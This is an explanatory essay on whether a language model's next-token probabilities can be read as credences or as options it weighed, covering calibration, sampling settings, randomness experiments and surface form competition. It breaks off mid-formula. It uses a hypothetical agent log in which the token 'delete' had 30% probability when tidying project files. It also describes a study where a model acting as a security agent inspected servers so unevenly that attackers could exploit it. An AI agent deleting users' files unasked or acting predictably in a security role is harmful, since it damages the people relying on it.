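# Reading a language model's next-token probabilities as weighed options or credences

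## What a next-token probability is and what people infer from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives every possible next token a probability. A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. Chatbots and coding assistants write by repeating this process one token at a time, and several companies that sell access to such models let customers see these probabilities. People who see that a word had a probability of 30% often conclude that the model was 30% confident in what the word says, or that it considered the word as an option. Whether either conclusion holds depends on where the probability comes from.

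### One step of generation

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. Software splits the question into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. The network turns these IDs into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Real vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens or more, but suppose this one contains only three city names, each a single token, with invented logits of 5.00 for Canberra, 4.31 for Sydney and 3.21 for Melbourne.

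A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give it in this form:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

Here $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, $N$ is the size of the vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, set to 1 for now. Exponentiation makes every score positive and keeps the scores in order, and dividing by the total makes them sum to 1. Canberra gets a probability of 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10. Only the differences between logits matter, so adding 10 to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged. Sydney's 0.30 is therefore its share of the total exponentiated score across the vocabulary.

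Once the network has produced the probabilities, a separate piece of software called the sampler draws one token at random, weighted by those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The longer text then goes back into the network. In Keeling and Street's example, the question of who directed *Fight Club* yields "David" on one pass, and the question plus "David" yields "Fincher" on the next. If the sampler draws "Sydney", everything the model writes afterwards continues a text that already gives Sydney as the answer.

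The probability of a longer answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the answer grows. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014, or one in 70,000. Computers handle such small numbers badly, so software works with logarithms, and developers usually see the figures as logprobs, where a probability of 100% is 0 and 30% is about −1.20. In the OpenAI forum thread *Confidence score for prompt response*, one developer warned a user against putting much trust in the product as a measure of confidence. Long answers get a low figure just because they are long, and a single improbable "and" where "the" was likelier lowers it further.

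### Settings that change the reported figure

Temperature divides the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities. At temperature 1, Canberra is twice as probable as Sydney. At 0.7 it is about 2.7 times as probable, and at 2 about 1.4 times. The last column of the table shows top-p, a different setting, with the temperature back at 1.

| Token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 2 | Top-p 0.8 |
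|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Sydney | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0 |

These columns all use the same logits from the network (5.00, 4.31 and 3.21) and differ only in temperature. Canberra's share approaches 100% as the temperature falls toward 0, and all three cities approach one third as the temperature rises without limit.

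Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With a threshold of 0.8, it keeps Canberra and Sydney and discards Melbourne. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of tokens. Keeling and Street point out that a top-p value near 0 would make almost any model look consistent, because the sampler would draw the same token nearly every time.

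Keeling and Street treat the effect of sampling settings on next-token probabilities as a real obstacle to reading confidence off a model's output. If a model has a degree of confidence, it should be found in the model's parameters, which a user does not change by turning up the temperature. They suggest privileging the settings that leave the learned distribution unchanged: the temperature used in training, typically 1, and a top-p of 1, which discards no tokens. This seems a reasonable way to choose which probability to discuss, but it gives no reason to think that the probability is a degree of confidence, and Keeling and Street do not claim that it does.

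Restricting a model's output can change a token's probability much more than temperature usually does. Developers often need answers in a fixed format, and OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes grammars that limit a model's output to strings the grammar accepts. For example, on a yes-or-no question, an unrestricted model might put 14% on "Yes", 6% on "No" and the other 80% on openings such as "It" or "That". Blocking everything except "Yes" and "No" and rescaling gives 70% and 30%. Someone who saw only the rescaled figures could not tell that the unrestricted model would most likely have begun its reply another way.

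Interfaces also differ in which stage they report. By default, vLLM, an open-source program for running models, returns logprobs from the network's raw output, before temperature or penalties are applied. At temperature 2, it would report 0.30 for Sydney even though the sampler would pick that token with probability 0.33. A flag switches the output to the adjusted values. The worked examples in OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023), a now-archived developer guide, run at temperature 0, where the top token should have all the probability. Yet the guide reports 97.23% for "Art" and 1.39% for "Sports" for the headline "Tennis Champion Showcases Hidden Talents in Symphony Orchestra Debut", so the figures must come from before the temperature setting took effect.

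Many users of the newest models cannot see token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the temperature, top-p and logprob settings from any request in which the model reasons before answering. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol cannot run without reasoning, though others in the family, such as GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, can. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. By contrast, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Google's Gemini models on Vertex AI would offer logprobs, with up to 20 alternatives per step, compared with five in OpenAI's 2023 guide. Anyone who runs a model with public weights can read every logit. A token probability quoted today therefore probably comes from an open model, an older one, or one with written reasoning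 switched off.

### Base models and assistants

The same question can also get different percentages from two versions of one network. Developers first train the network to predict text. The network assigns probabilities to the next token, and the training procedure compares them with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the network's parameters slightly to make that token more probable next time. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a question about Australia's capital, the model may answer it or add four more quiz questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant through fine-tuning on example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Both versions use a final softmax to produce percentages, but only the base model's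 percentages come purely from training to match text, so 30% may not mean the same thing in both.

### Two inferences from one number

OpenAI's 2023 guide tells developers that logprobs let them "gauge the model's confidence in its output or explore alternative responses the model considered". The claim that logprobs measure confidence needs different evidence from the claim that the model considered alternatives.

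A credence is a degree of confidence that a proposition is true. The credence inference goes from "this token has probability 30%" to "the model is 30% confident in what it says". In the capital example, a reader who makes this inference concludes that the model is 30% confident in the false claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

The deliberation inference goes from "this token has probability 30%" to "the model considered this option". Suppose a company has an agent, a model that acts through software tools, tidy up a folder of old project files. The log shows that at the point that determined what happened to the files, the token "archive" had probability 70% and "delete" had 30%. The sampler drew "archive", so the files are safe. A manager who reads the log may still be alarmed, because it looks as if the agent seriously considered deleting them.

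Reading a token's probability as a credence requires a proposition for the confidence to be about. When "Sydney" is the answer to a question, there is a fairly natural one. The proposition for "delete" is much less clear. It could be that deletion is the right action, that the user wants it, or only that logs of this kind tend to continue with that word. Some tokens have no corresponding proposition. In the autocompletion section of OpenAI's guide, gpt-4o-mini had to complete "My least favorite TV show" and assigned 49.25% to "is" and 49.25% to "My", which presumably starts the sentence over. These probabilities aren't credences in anything, except perhaps in how the reply will begin.

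The deliberation inference does not require a proposition, but it is correct only if the network, while computing its output, represented deletion as a possible action and compared it with archiving. Comparing actions is only one of many ways the network could have produced the percentage.

Either inference can fail while the other holds. A table of old weather records might show that rain followed 30% of days like today. That 30% could be an excellent forecast even though nothing in the table weighed rain against sunshine. Conversely, a programmer could write software that compares the consequences of deleting and archiving, determines that archiving is better, and still picks "delete" 30% of the time for variety. That software weighed the options, but its 30% doesn't reflect any doubt about which is better.

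Researchers and engineers make both inferences. Dong tells developers that logprobs give "a direct measure of the model's confidence", and says of two rejected labels with low probabilities that the model "considered them much less likely". In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence the models stated in words, and they recommend using these probabilities for "gauging the inner doubts of these models".

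Chen, Didisheim and Somoza (2025), in the finance paper *Out of the (Black)Box*, call a model's probabilities its "inner beliefs" and use them to study "the belief-formation process within LLMs". They had GPT-4 label 10,000 news items about individual firms as positive or negative, and compared the labels with the firms' stock returns on the same day. They measured the model's inner confidence by how far the probabilities of the two labels were from an even split. The labels agreed with the market about 72.5% of the time in the tenth of cases with the highest confidence, and less than 50% of the time in the lower tenths. They also fed articles to the model a fragment at a time and tracked how the probabilities changed, which they describe as a study of its decision process.

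The market result is decent evidence that the probability carries information about accuracy. It is less clear whether the probability is evidence of belief, and another finding in the same paper gives some reason for doubt. When Chen and colleagues asked for a random digit from 0 to 9, the probabilities favoured 7. No answer to that request is true or false, so the extra probability on 7 cannot be confidence that 7 is correct. They attribute it to patterns in the training text.

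Keeling and Street think that most researchers who talk about a model's beliefs and doubts mean it literally, not as shorthand. Engineers who only wanted a useful warning signal would not need to care whether it reflected anything inside the model. But many of these researchers say they want honest systems that report their own confidence faithfully, and that aim makes sense only if there is a confidence to report. Keeling and Street argue that it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and that the usual ways of measuring credences might fail to detect them even if they exist. They worry that output probabilities attach to tokens, which are bits of text, whereas credences attach to propositions. If a model gives "True" a probability of 75% after the statement that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, a further argument is needed to connect that probability to a credence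 that he directed it.

### Calibration, ECE and AUROC

Part of the credence inference can be tested without settling whether models have mental states. We can check whether the probabilities behave like a sensible person's degrees of confidence. The usual standard is calibration, which means that 70% of the answers given a probability of 70% are correct. Calibration is a property of many answers together, so the 30% given to Sydney is not a mistake in itself. Even with a perfectly calibrated model, seven in ten of the answers given 30% are wrong.

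Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of answers is from perfect calibration. The procedure sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers 90% confidence, and four of those (80%) are right, so the gap is 10 points. It gives the other five 60%, and two (40%) are right, so the gap is 20 points. The groups are the same size, so the ECE is the plain average, 15 points or 0.15. Perfect calibration would give 0. Results depend somewhat on the grouping, and Bentegeac and colleagues use a variant that adapts the groups to the spread of the data.

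A different score, AUROC, measures only whether right answers tend to get higher confidence scores than wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The six right and four wrong answers above form 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher score in 12 pairs, the wrong answer has the higher score in 2, and the two tie in 10. The AUROC is therefore (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

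One of these scores can easily improve while the other stays the same or gets worse. Relabelling the 90% answers as 80% and the 60% answers as 40% lowers the ECE to 0 but leaves the AUROC at 0.71, because the order of the answers has not changed. Giving all ten answers 60% also lowers the ECE to 0, because six of the ten are right, but the AUROC falls to 0.5 and the number is useless for deciding which answers to check. A hospital that wants to send doubtful answers to a doctor mainly needs a good AUROC and can choose its cut-off by trial, but someone who wants to read 30% as "wrong seven times in ten" needs calibration.

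Both scores compare probabilities with outcomes, so neither is evidence about whether a model deliberated. The weather table could score well on both without deliberating. Finding out whether an agent weighed deleting the files would require examining what the network computed before it produced the percentages.

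## A forecast of text, a best answer and an estimate of the world

In pretraining, the stage that produces a base model, the cross-entropy loss scores the network's forecast of each token in the training text. The loss for a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave it. A probability of 70% gives a loss of 0.36, 30% gives 1.20, and 1% gives 4.61, in units called nats. Training lowers the average loss.

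Suppose 1,000 writers have all written "The capital of Australia is", and 700 continue with "Canberra" and 300 with "Sydney". If the network gives Canberra a probability of $q$ and Sydney the rest, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

The slope of this curve is $-0.7/q + 0.3/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = 0.7$.

| Probability of "Canberra" | Probability of "Sydney" | Average loss (nats) |
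|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

Raising the probability from 0.70 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.35 nats for each of the 700 writers who are right but raises it by 3.4 for each of the 300 who are wrong, so the total loss goes up. With a full vocabulary too, the loss is lowest when every token's probability equals its share of the continuations.

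The calculation doesn't use the fact that Canberra is the capital. A network that represented this fact perfectly would still get the lowest loss by giving "Sydney" 30%, because that is how often these writers make the mistake. The 30% is a forecast of their error, so it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network is 30% confident that Sydney is the capital.

The forecast also depends on who seems to be writing. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 sentences come from reference works, where 95% have "Canberra", and 500 come from a chat forum, where 45% do. The total with "Canberra" is still 700. A network that can tell from the earlier text which kind of source it is reading does best by giving "Canberra" 95% in reference works and 45% in the forum, which lowers the average loss from 0.61 to 0.44. The 50-point difference comes from the sources, since the facts about Australia are the same in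 both.

### Three distributions over the same words

Wagner and Abend (2026) start from the gap between text and fact in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper that first appeared in 2025. They argue that researchers often treat three different distributions as one. The source distribution describes how often writers continue a text in each way. The response distribution describes how often a system that aims to answer well gives each answer. The event distribution describes how likely each outcome is in the world.

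Their running example is a coin biased toward heads. The table assumes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time and, for illustration, that 75% of the people who write about such tosses say "heads".

| Distribution | What determines it | Ideal probability of "heads" |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What people write | 0.75 |
| Response | What a good guesser should say | 1.00 |
| Event | How the coin lands | 0.60 |

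A model that forecast the text perfectly would give 0.75. Wagner and Abend call a model that exactly matches its source distribution an ideal estimator. They accept that no real network reaches this standard, but use it to work out what a model's probabilities would be if training succeeded completely. If even an ideal estimator's probabilities differ from the odds in the world, better pretraining won't remove the difference.

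To find out when a forecast of text matches an estimate of the world, they imagine a writer who has beliefs about an event and some way of putting them into words, and consider three cases. In the simplest, several strings describe the same event, such as "Heads" and "The coin landed on Heads", so their probabilities partly reflect how people prefer to phrase things.

In another case, the writer has seen the outcome. If writers always report what they saw faithfully, the probability of the word "heads" equals the probability of heads. This is the most favourable case for reading token probabilities as estimates of the world. This reading fails if writers lie, see badly or leave out the obvious. Leaving out the obvious produces reporting bias, a gap between how often something occurs and how often people mention it.

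Wagner and Abend illustrate this with work by Paik and colleagues (2021), who found language models biased toward describing bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. In an invented example, people write about 1,000 bananas, of which 900 are yellow and 100 are green. They mention the colour of 2% of the yellow ones and half of the green ones, so the text describes 18 bananas as yellow and 50 as green. When a colour word is due, a perfect forecast of the text gives "green" a probability of 74%, although only 10% of the bananas are green.

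In the remaining case the writer has not seen the outcome and has to guess. The probability of reading "heads" is then a sum over the ways a writer might turn a belief into a guess. In simplified notation,

$$P(\text{heads}) = \sum_f P(f)\,P(f\text{ gives heads})$$

where $f$ is one such way of guessing. Suppose every writer correctly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. If 80% of them always name the likelier side, and the other 20% guess heads six times in ten, the probability of "heads" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.92. Nobody in this population is 92% confident of heads, but an ideal estimator trained on their guesses would give it 92%.

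Text matches the world here only if writers have accurate beliefs and guess in proportion to them. Wagner and Abend think both conditions often fail. The second is particularly doubtful, because a writer who wants to be right does better by always giving the answer they think most likely.

### Why accuracy favours a single answer

If a guesser says "heads" with probability $q$ and the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the guesser's accuracy is

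$$A(q) = 0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, guessing heads with probability $q = 0.6$ is right 52% of the time, while always guessing heads is right 60% of the time. Accuracy rises linearly with $q$, so a system trained to maximize it should put all its probability on its best guess, however slight the coin's bias. Cross-entropy loss is lowest when $q$ equals the true proportion, so a system trained to minimize it should spread its probability across the outcomes in that proportion.

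This matters because the language models most people use are assistants, which developers train to give good answers. An assistant trained purely for accuracy should say "Canberra" every time, even if its evidence favoured Canberra only slightly. Its probability of 100% would show which answer the evidence favoured, but not how strongly.

In practice, training mixes the two objectives. Fine-tuning on example answers still uses the cross-entropy loss, but the text to forecast is now helpful responses. Reinforcement learning rewards individual answers, which favours concentrating probability on the best one, but developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained distribution. So an assistant's probabilities probably fall somewhere between a forecast of text and a pure choice of the best answer, and it's hard to say where.

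The prompt can also move a model from one distribution toward another. Wagner and Abend describe three ways of reading an event's probability off a model's next-token distribution:

- A naïve description gives the model the start of a statement, such as "Paris is the capital of", and compares the probability of "France" with the alternatives.
- A zero-shot instruction puts the same matter as a question and leaves a space for the answer.
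- A few-shot instruction adds worked examples first, such as the same question about Madrid with the answer "Spain".

The naïve description gives a forecast of text. The other two give a distribution over responses, because text that follows a question usually comes from someone trying to answer it. This can affect even a base model, which hasn't been trained as an assistant.

The difference is easy to miss when two prompts seem to request the same information. After "The keys to the cabinet", the probability of "are" should be close to its frequency in the training text, say 70%. If the prompt instead quotes the fragment and asks which word is most likely to come next, the right answer is "are", and a good answerer gives it every time. Wagner and Abend criticise Hu and Levy (2023) for expecting a perfect model to give identical probabilities in the two cases. On their account, a gap need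 not be a defect in the model. This seems right, because the first prompt calls for a forecast and the second only for the most likely word.

### What people believe and what is true

Wagner and Abend consider whether polling a population would avoid the problem, since a large enough sample of opinion averages out individual quirks. Their example is the question of whether the Earth is flat or round. They compare two possible models, using figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults. One says "round" 80% of the time, "flat" 10% and "not sure" 10%. The other always answers that most people believe the Earth is round and that a minority believe it is flat despite the scientific evidence.

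The first model matches the survey over many conversations, but one user in ten is told that the Earth is flat, with no sign that anyone disagrees. The second tells every user how opinion is divided. The 10% measures how many people hold the belief, so a model with access to the scientific evidence should not treat it as the probability that the belief is true. Raw text is a worse guide than the survey to how common a belief is, because people with unusual or dominant views write more than their share.

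The share of people who give an answer can also be lower than the confidence that answer deserves. If 101 judges answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Wagner and Abend make this point without the figures, and note that it holds only when the judges' errors are independent. People who think Sydney is Australia's capital probably don't err independently, since its size and fame mislead them all. So to turn a share of writers into a reasonable degree of confidence, we need to know why the writers disagree, and we can't learn that from the share alone.

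### Is overconfidence a category error?

Researchers often compare an assistant's probability of generating an answer with how often such answers are right. They find the probability too high and usually call this overconfidence, a failure of calibration. Wagner and Abend call the comparison a category error. A model trained to answer well should give its best guess nearly every time, even if its best guesses are right only 60% of the time. Its generation probability would then be close to 100% and its expected calibration error (ECE) about 0.4, even though it was doing what it was trained to do.

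Their main dispute is with Yona, Aharoni and Geva's *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024). That paper measures a model's intrinsic uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. It compares this consistency with how decisively the model words its answers. The two did not match in the models tested, and the paper concludes that these models fail to convey their uncertainty faithfully.

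One of its example questions is when a man named Mark Bils was born. Suppose one model replies "March 22, 1958", another says it thinks he was born on that date but isn't sure, and each gives the same date in every sample. By the measure of Yona and colleagues, both have high intrinsic confidence, so the second model's hedge is unnecessary. Wagner and Abend reply that both models should repeat the date as long as no other date is more likely, even if the evidence for it is weak. On this view the hedge may be accurate, and the repetition shows only that the model has a best guess.

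*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) still uses the disputed measure, defining intrinsic confidence by whether repeated samples contradict an answer. It reports that current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on how well their wording tracks this confidence, where 0.5 means the two are unrelated. If Wagner and Abend are right, some of this shortfall comes from comparing the wording with the wrong quantity.

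Their argument is stronger against treating agreement between samples as confidence than against treating disagreement as doubt. A model that purely maximised accuracy would vary its answers only when they were tied, so a model that gives four different birth dates in four samples is not behaving that way. Most likely, no date was much more probable than the others. Repeated sampling therefore probably detects some uncertainty in real models, even if a model trained perfectly for accuracy would show none.

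Wagner and Abend also cite the common finding of overconfidence as evidence for their framework, which predicts it. This evidence is fairly weak, because a model that overestimated the reliability of its knowledge could produce the same pattern. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to show that overconfidence grows as training puts more weight on accuracy, while the model's knowledge stays about the same.

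The paper devotes only a short section to the opposing view, which it divides into two positions. Some people hold that forecasts of text, perhaps after a simple transformation, are reliable estimates of world events. Others hold that the probabilities are usable even when the prompt requests an answer. A defender of either position could point out that an estimate can be useful even if its source is not theoretically ideal. Bentegeac and colleagues, studying medicine, and Chen and colleagues, studying the stock market, both found that answers with higher token probabilities tended to be more accurate. If answers given a probability of 95% are right 70% of the time, a user can learn to read 95% as 70%, at least for similar questions.

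This defence is compatible with much of the paper, which makes an exception for training a separate probability estimator. A correction learned from questions with known answers could count as a simple estimator of this kind. But the correction has to be learned from outcomes, and it may fail on a different kind of question, a different prompt or a later version of the model. The token probability is then one input to an estimate of the world rather than the estimate itself, because the estimate needs the correction to be reliable.

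Wagner and Abend's preferred remedy is second-order prediction, in which the model states a probability as part of its answer. Rewarding accuracy then favors the answer "60%" when that is the accurate probability. The abstract on the conference's website, under the title *Position: Express Your Doubts*, calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The May 2026 version of the paper softens this to "a theoretically sound method".

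That version also acknowledges that the remedy currently has several problems. Stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though the paper cites evidence that they are better calibrated than token probabilities. Words and round numbers limit how precisely a model can express a distribution, and listing every option with a score is impractical for long outputs such as stories. Wagner and Abend attribute these problems to current models rather than to the objective, and think better training could remove them. The distinction is reasonable, but it means their case is mainly about what developers should aim for. Anyone choosing between stated and token probabilities today still has to compare their track records.

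### Coins, dice and marbles

Questions about the world make it hard to separate a model's knowledge from its way of answering, because nobody knows what its estimate of the odds should be. Questions about coins, dice and other chance set-ups avoid this problem because the correct odds are known and most models can state them.

In *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025), GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek chat model received ten such prompts, including ones to flip a coin, roll a die and pick a playing card. The prompts told the models to reply only with the result. The experimenters took five samples per prompt and recorded the token probabilities, then repeated the test with words such as "fair" or "uniformly at random" added. Every reply was a possible outcome, but the probabilities were far from the odds:

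| Request | Model | Correct probability | Probability of the model's reply | With "fair" or "uniformly at random" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | GPT-4.1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Roll a die | GPT-4.1 | 0.167 | 0.96 | 0.924 |
| Pick a card | DeepSeek | 0.019 | 0.6 | 0.994 |

Both models produced "heads" and "4" in every sample. DeepSeek's most probable card was the seven of hearts, and the instruction to choose uniformly at random raised that card's probability. In separate conversations, the same models gave the correct odds.

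This is a direct counterexample to the credence inference. A probability of 1.0 on "heads", read as a credence, means certainty that a fair coin landed heads, yet the same model gives the chance as one half. No coin was tossed, so there was no true answer to be confident about, as with the random digit in Chen and colleagues' study.

The accuracy argument does not explain the result either. Any way of guessing a fair coin flip is right half the time, so concentrating the probability on "heads" does not make a model more accurate. A user who asks for a random outcome also wants variety, so a model that responded well would split its replies evenly.

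Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* that when a text implies odds, the token probabilities should match them. In one example, Tommy blindly takes a marble from a bag of 98 blue and 99 red marbles. GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%, although the odds imply about 50%. Across more than 200,000 templated problems, irrelevant features often influenced the models' outputs. GPT-4o-mini tended to pick whichever option came first, and Llama-3.1-8B whichever came second.

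The experimenters had told the assistants to match their outputs to the numbers in the text, so the defence that the model was only giving its best answer is weak here. The results for base models are harder to interpret. On the marble problems, base models put only 30% to 54% of their probability on the listed colours, since a story can continue in many other ways. The post-trained versions put more on those colours, up to nearly 100%, but generally concentrated it too heavily on one of them.

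Even a small bias in a model's replies can matter when other people can exploit it. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, choosing each with equal probability. An attacker who learns the agent's habits will strike the server it inspects least. If the inspections are perfectly even, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. Over 1,024 independent calls to each of three Gemini models, the inspections were so uneven that the attacker's success rates ranged from 96.6% to 99.9%.

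The same paper tested the models on random numbers, colours and directions. The observed frequencies failed statistical tests of fit by huge margins, and changing the temperature did not fix them. A Qwen3 model asked for a number from 1 to 100 without written reasoning answered 42 every time. Asked for a random digit, the post-trained Qwen3-8B put 66% of its first-token probability on one digit, while its base version put no more than 14% on any digit. This fits the idea that a forecast of text spreads probability over what many different people might write, and that post-training narrows the spread. However, an even spread over digits is only a small part of what a base model forecasts.

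These failures occur in more than one group of models. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 probability distributions, with 1,000 separate calls for each. Ten of the 11 models failed on every distribution. Even when models wrote all 1,000 numbers in one response, and so could adjust to what they had already written, the median model passed only 7% of the tests.

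Gu and colleagues also found that when the prompt supplied a random number between 0 and 1, larger models could convert it correctly into a draw from the requested distribution. Since these models had the odds right and could do the arithmetic, their difficulty was in producing token probabilities that matched the odds. This supports Wagner and Abend's advice that for a request such as "choose a random number", the model should report the odds and something else should make the draw.

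Training can supply some of the missing ability. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters, on 1,988 prompts that each request one random number from a named distribution. One method trained the model on the correct probability of every possible next token. The other trained it on random draws with the ordinary cross-entropy loss, so the Canberra calculation applies to numbers instead of cities. If a number makes up 30% of the draws, the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of 30%.

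Both methods worked on kinds of distribution absent from the training data, and cut the typical error by a factor of two to four. The change also extended to requests with no stated odds, such as naming a random city. In Gemma-3-27B, the first method raised the number of first tokens needed to cover 90% of the probability from 2.3 to 63. Performance on some other tasks got worse, most clearly in arithmetic, where scores on a set of school mathematics problems fell substantially.

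The result weakens one of Wagner and Abend's arguments. They write that removing a model's tendency toward heads would require changing the data or the loss, while stated probabilities, they say, face no such fundamental obstacle. Baldelli and colleagues changed both, and their first method took only 189 training updates. But they could compute the right probabilities in advance. For the chance that a patient has a disease or a company defaults, developers would have to train on a large, unbiased record of what actually happened, and most text about the world is not such a record.

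## When probability is spread over wordings rather than answers

In the coin and die experiments, the models were prompted to reply with only the result, so the probability of the word "heads" was also the probability of that answer. But most replies are longer than one word. A model assigns probabilities to strings of text, and many strings can give the same answer.

Suppose a user asks an assistant "What is the capital of France?" The table below gives invented probabilities for the first token of the reply. The third column gives the share of replies starting with that token that go on to name Paris.

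| First token | Probability | Share that name Paris | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.300 |
| "The" | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.446 |
| "It" | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.198 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.047 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.99 |

About 99% of full replies give Paris as the answer, but only 30% begin with that word. Most of the remaining probability is on "The" and "It", which usually begin sentences that end in "Paris". Someone who read the 30% as a credence would conclude that the model is unsure of an answer it almost always gets right.

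A high next-token probability can also be mistaken for confidence in an answer. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might put 99% on "The", continue with "capital city is", and then split 70% to 30% between "Canberra" and "Sydney". The 99% measures only how likely the reply is to start with "The". The uncertainty about the city appears four tokens later, and the 30% for "Sydney" depends on the words already written. Replies that open with "I think it's" may name Sydney more often than replies that open with "The capital city is", so the split in one reply may not match the split across all replies.

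The same problem affects the agent that tidied the folder of old project files. In its log, "delete" had a probability of 30%, but one token does not determine an action. If 28 of those 30 percentage points lead to "delete the empty subfolders" and 2 lead to "delete the project files", the outcome the manager worries about has only a 2% probability through "delete". Some of the 70% on "archive" might also lead to "archive a summary and remove the originals", which would raise the total probability of losing the files.

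To find the probability of an answer, we have to add up the probabilities of all the strings that give it. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write this as

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} P(s \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} \prod_i P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the set of strings that share a meaning, and $s_i$ is the $i$-th token of $s$. The product gives the probability of one string, and the sum adds these probabilities for all strings in $c$. Nobody can list every way of saying that the capital is Paris, so researchers either score a short list of answers or sample full replies and group them by meaning.

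### Competition between wordings

For years, a standard way to give a language model a multiple-choice test was to compute the probability of each listed option as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as the model's choice. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, argued that this underestimates what models can do. One of their questions asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model might give a high probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but isn't on the list. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so the probability given to "bathtub" is unavailable to "whirlpool bath", and "puddle" may be the most probable of the four options.

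A correct answer can also rank below a wrong one because its wording is rare. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada", but according to Holtzman and colleagues it ranks "Canada" higher if the tester replaces "USA" with "U.S. of A."

Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a question-free stub such as "the answer is:". Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.0004 after the question and 0.000001 after the stub, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. The puddle has the higher raw probability, but the bath has the higher corrected score, because the question makes the bath 400 times as probable and the puddle only 10 times.

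With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on an easy set of school science questions. The gains are only indirect evidence that wordings compete for probability, because dividing by the second probability could help for other reasons.

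Holtzman and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by reversing a task in which the model chooses a cause, such as whether a bar closed because "it was crowded" or because "it was 3am". They scored the same statement about the bar after each of the two causes. With only one string to score, no wording can take probability from another, and all the scoring methods did well.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, set out to measure the competition itself. They define it as

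$$\text{SFC} = \sum_{\ell \in L} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

where $L$ is the list of options and $G_\ell$ contains every string that means the same as option $\ell$, including $\ell$ itself. The formula adds up the probability that has gone to unlisted synonyms of the listed options. We can't compute it exactly without a complete list of synonyms, but it can't exceed the total probability of all unlisted strings. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the total probability of the listed options PMA, for probability mass on answer choices, so the competition is at most $1 - \text{PMA}$.

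This bound gives a simple test of whether competition could have changed the model's choice. It could not if

$$1 - \text{PMA} < P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(y_2 \mid x)$$

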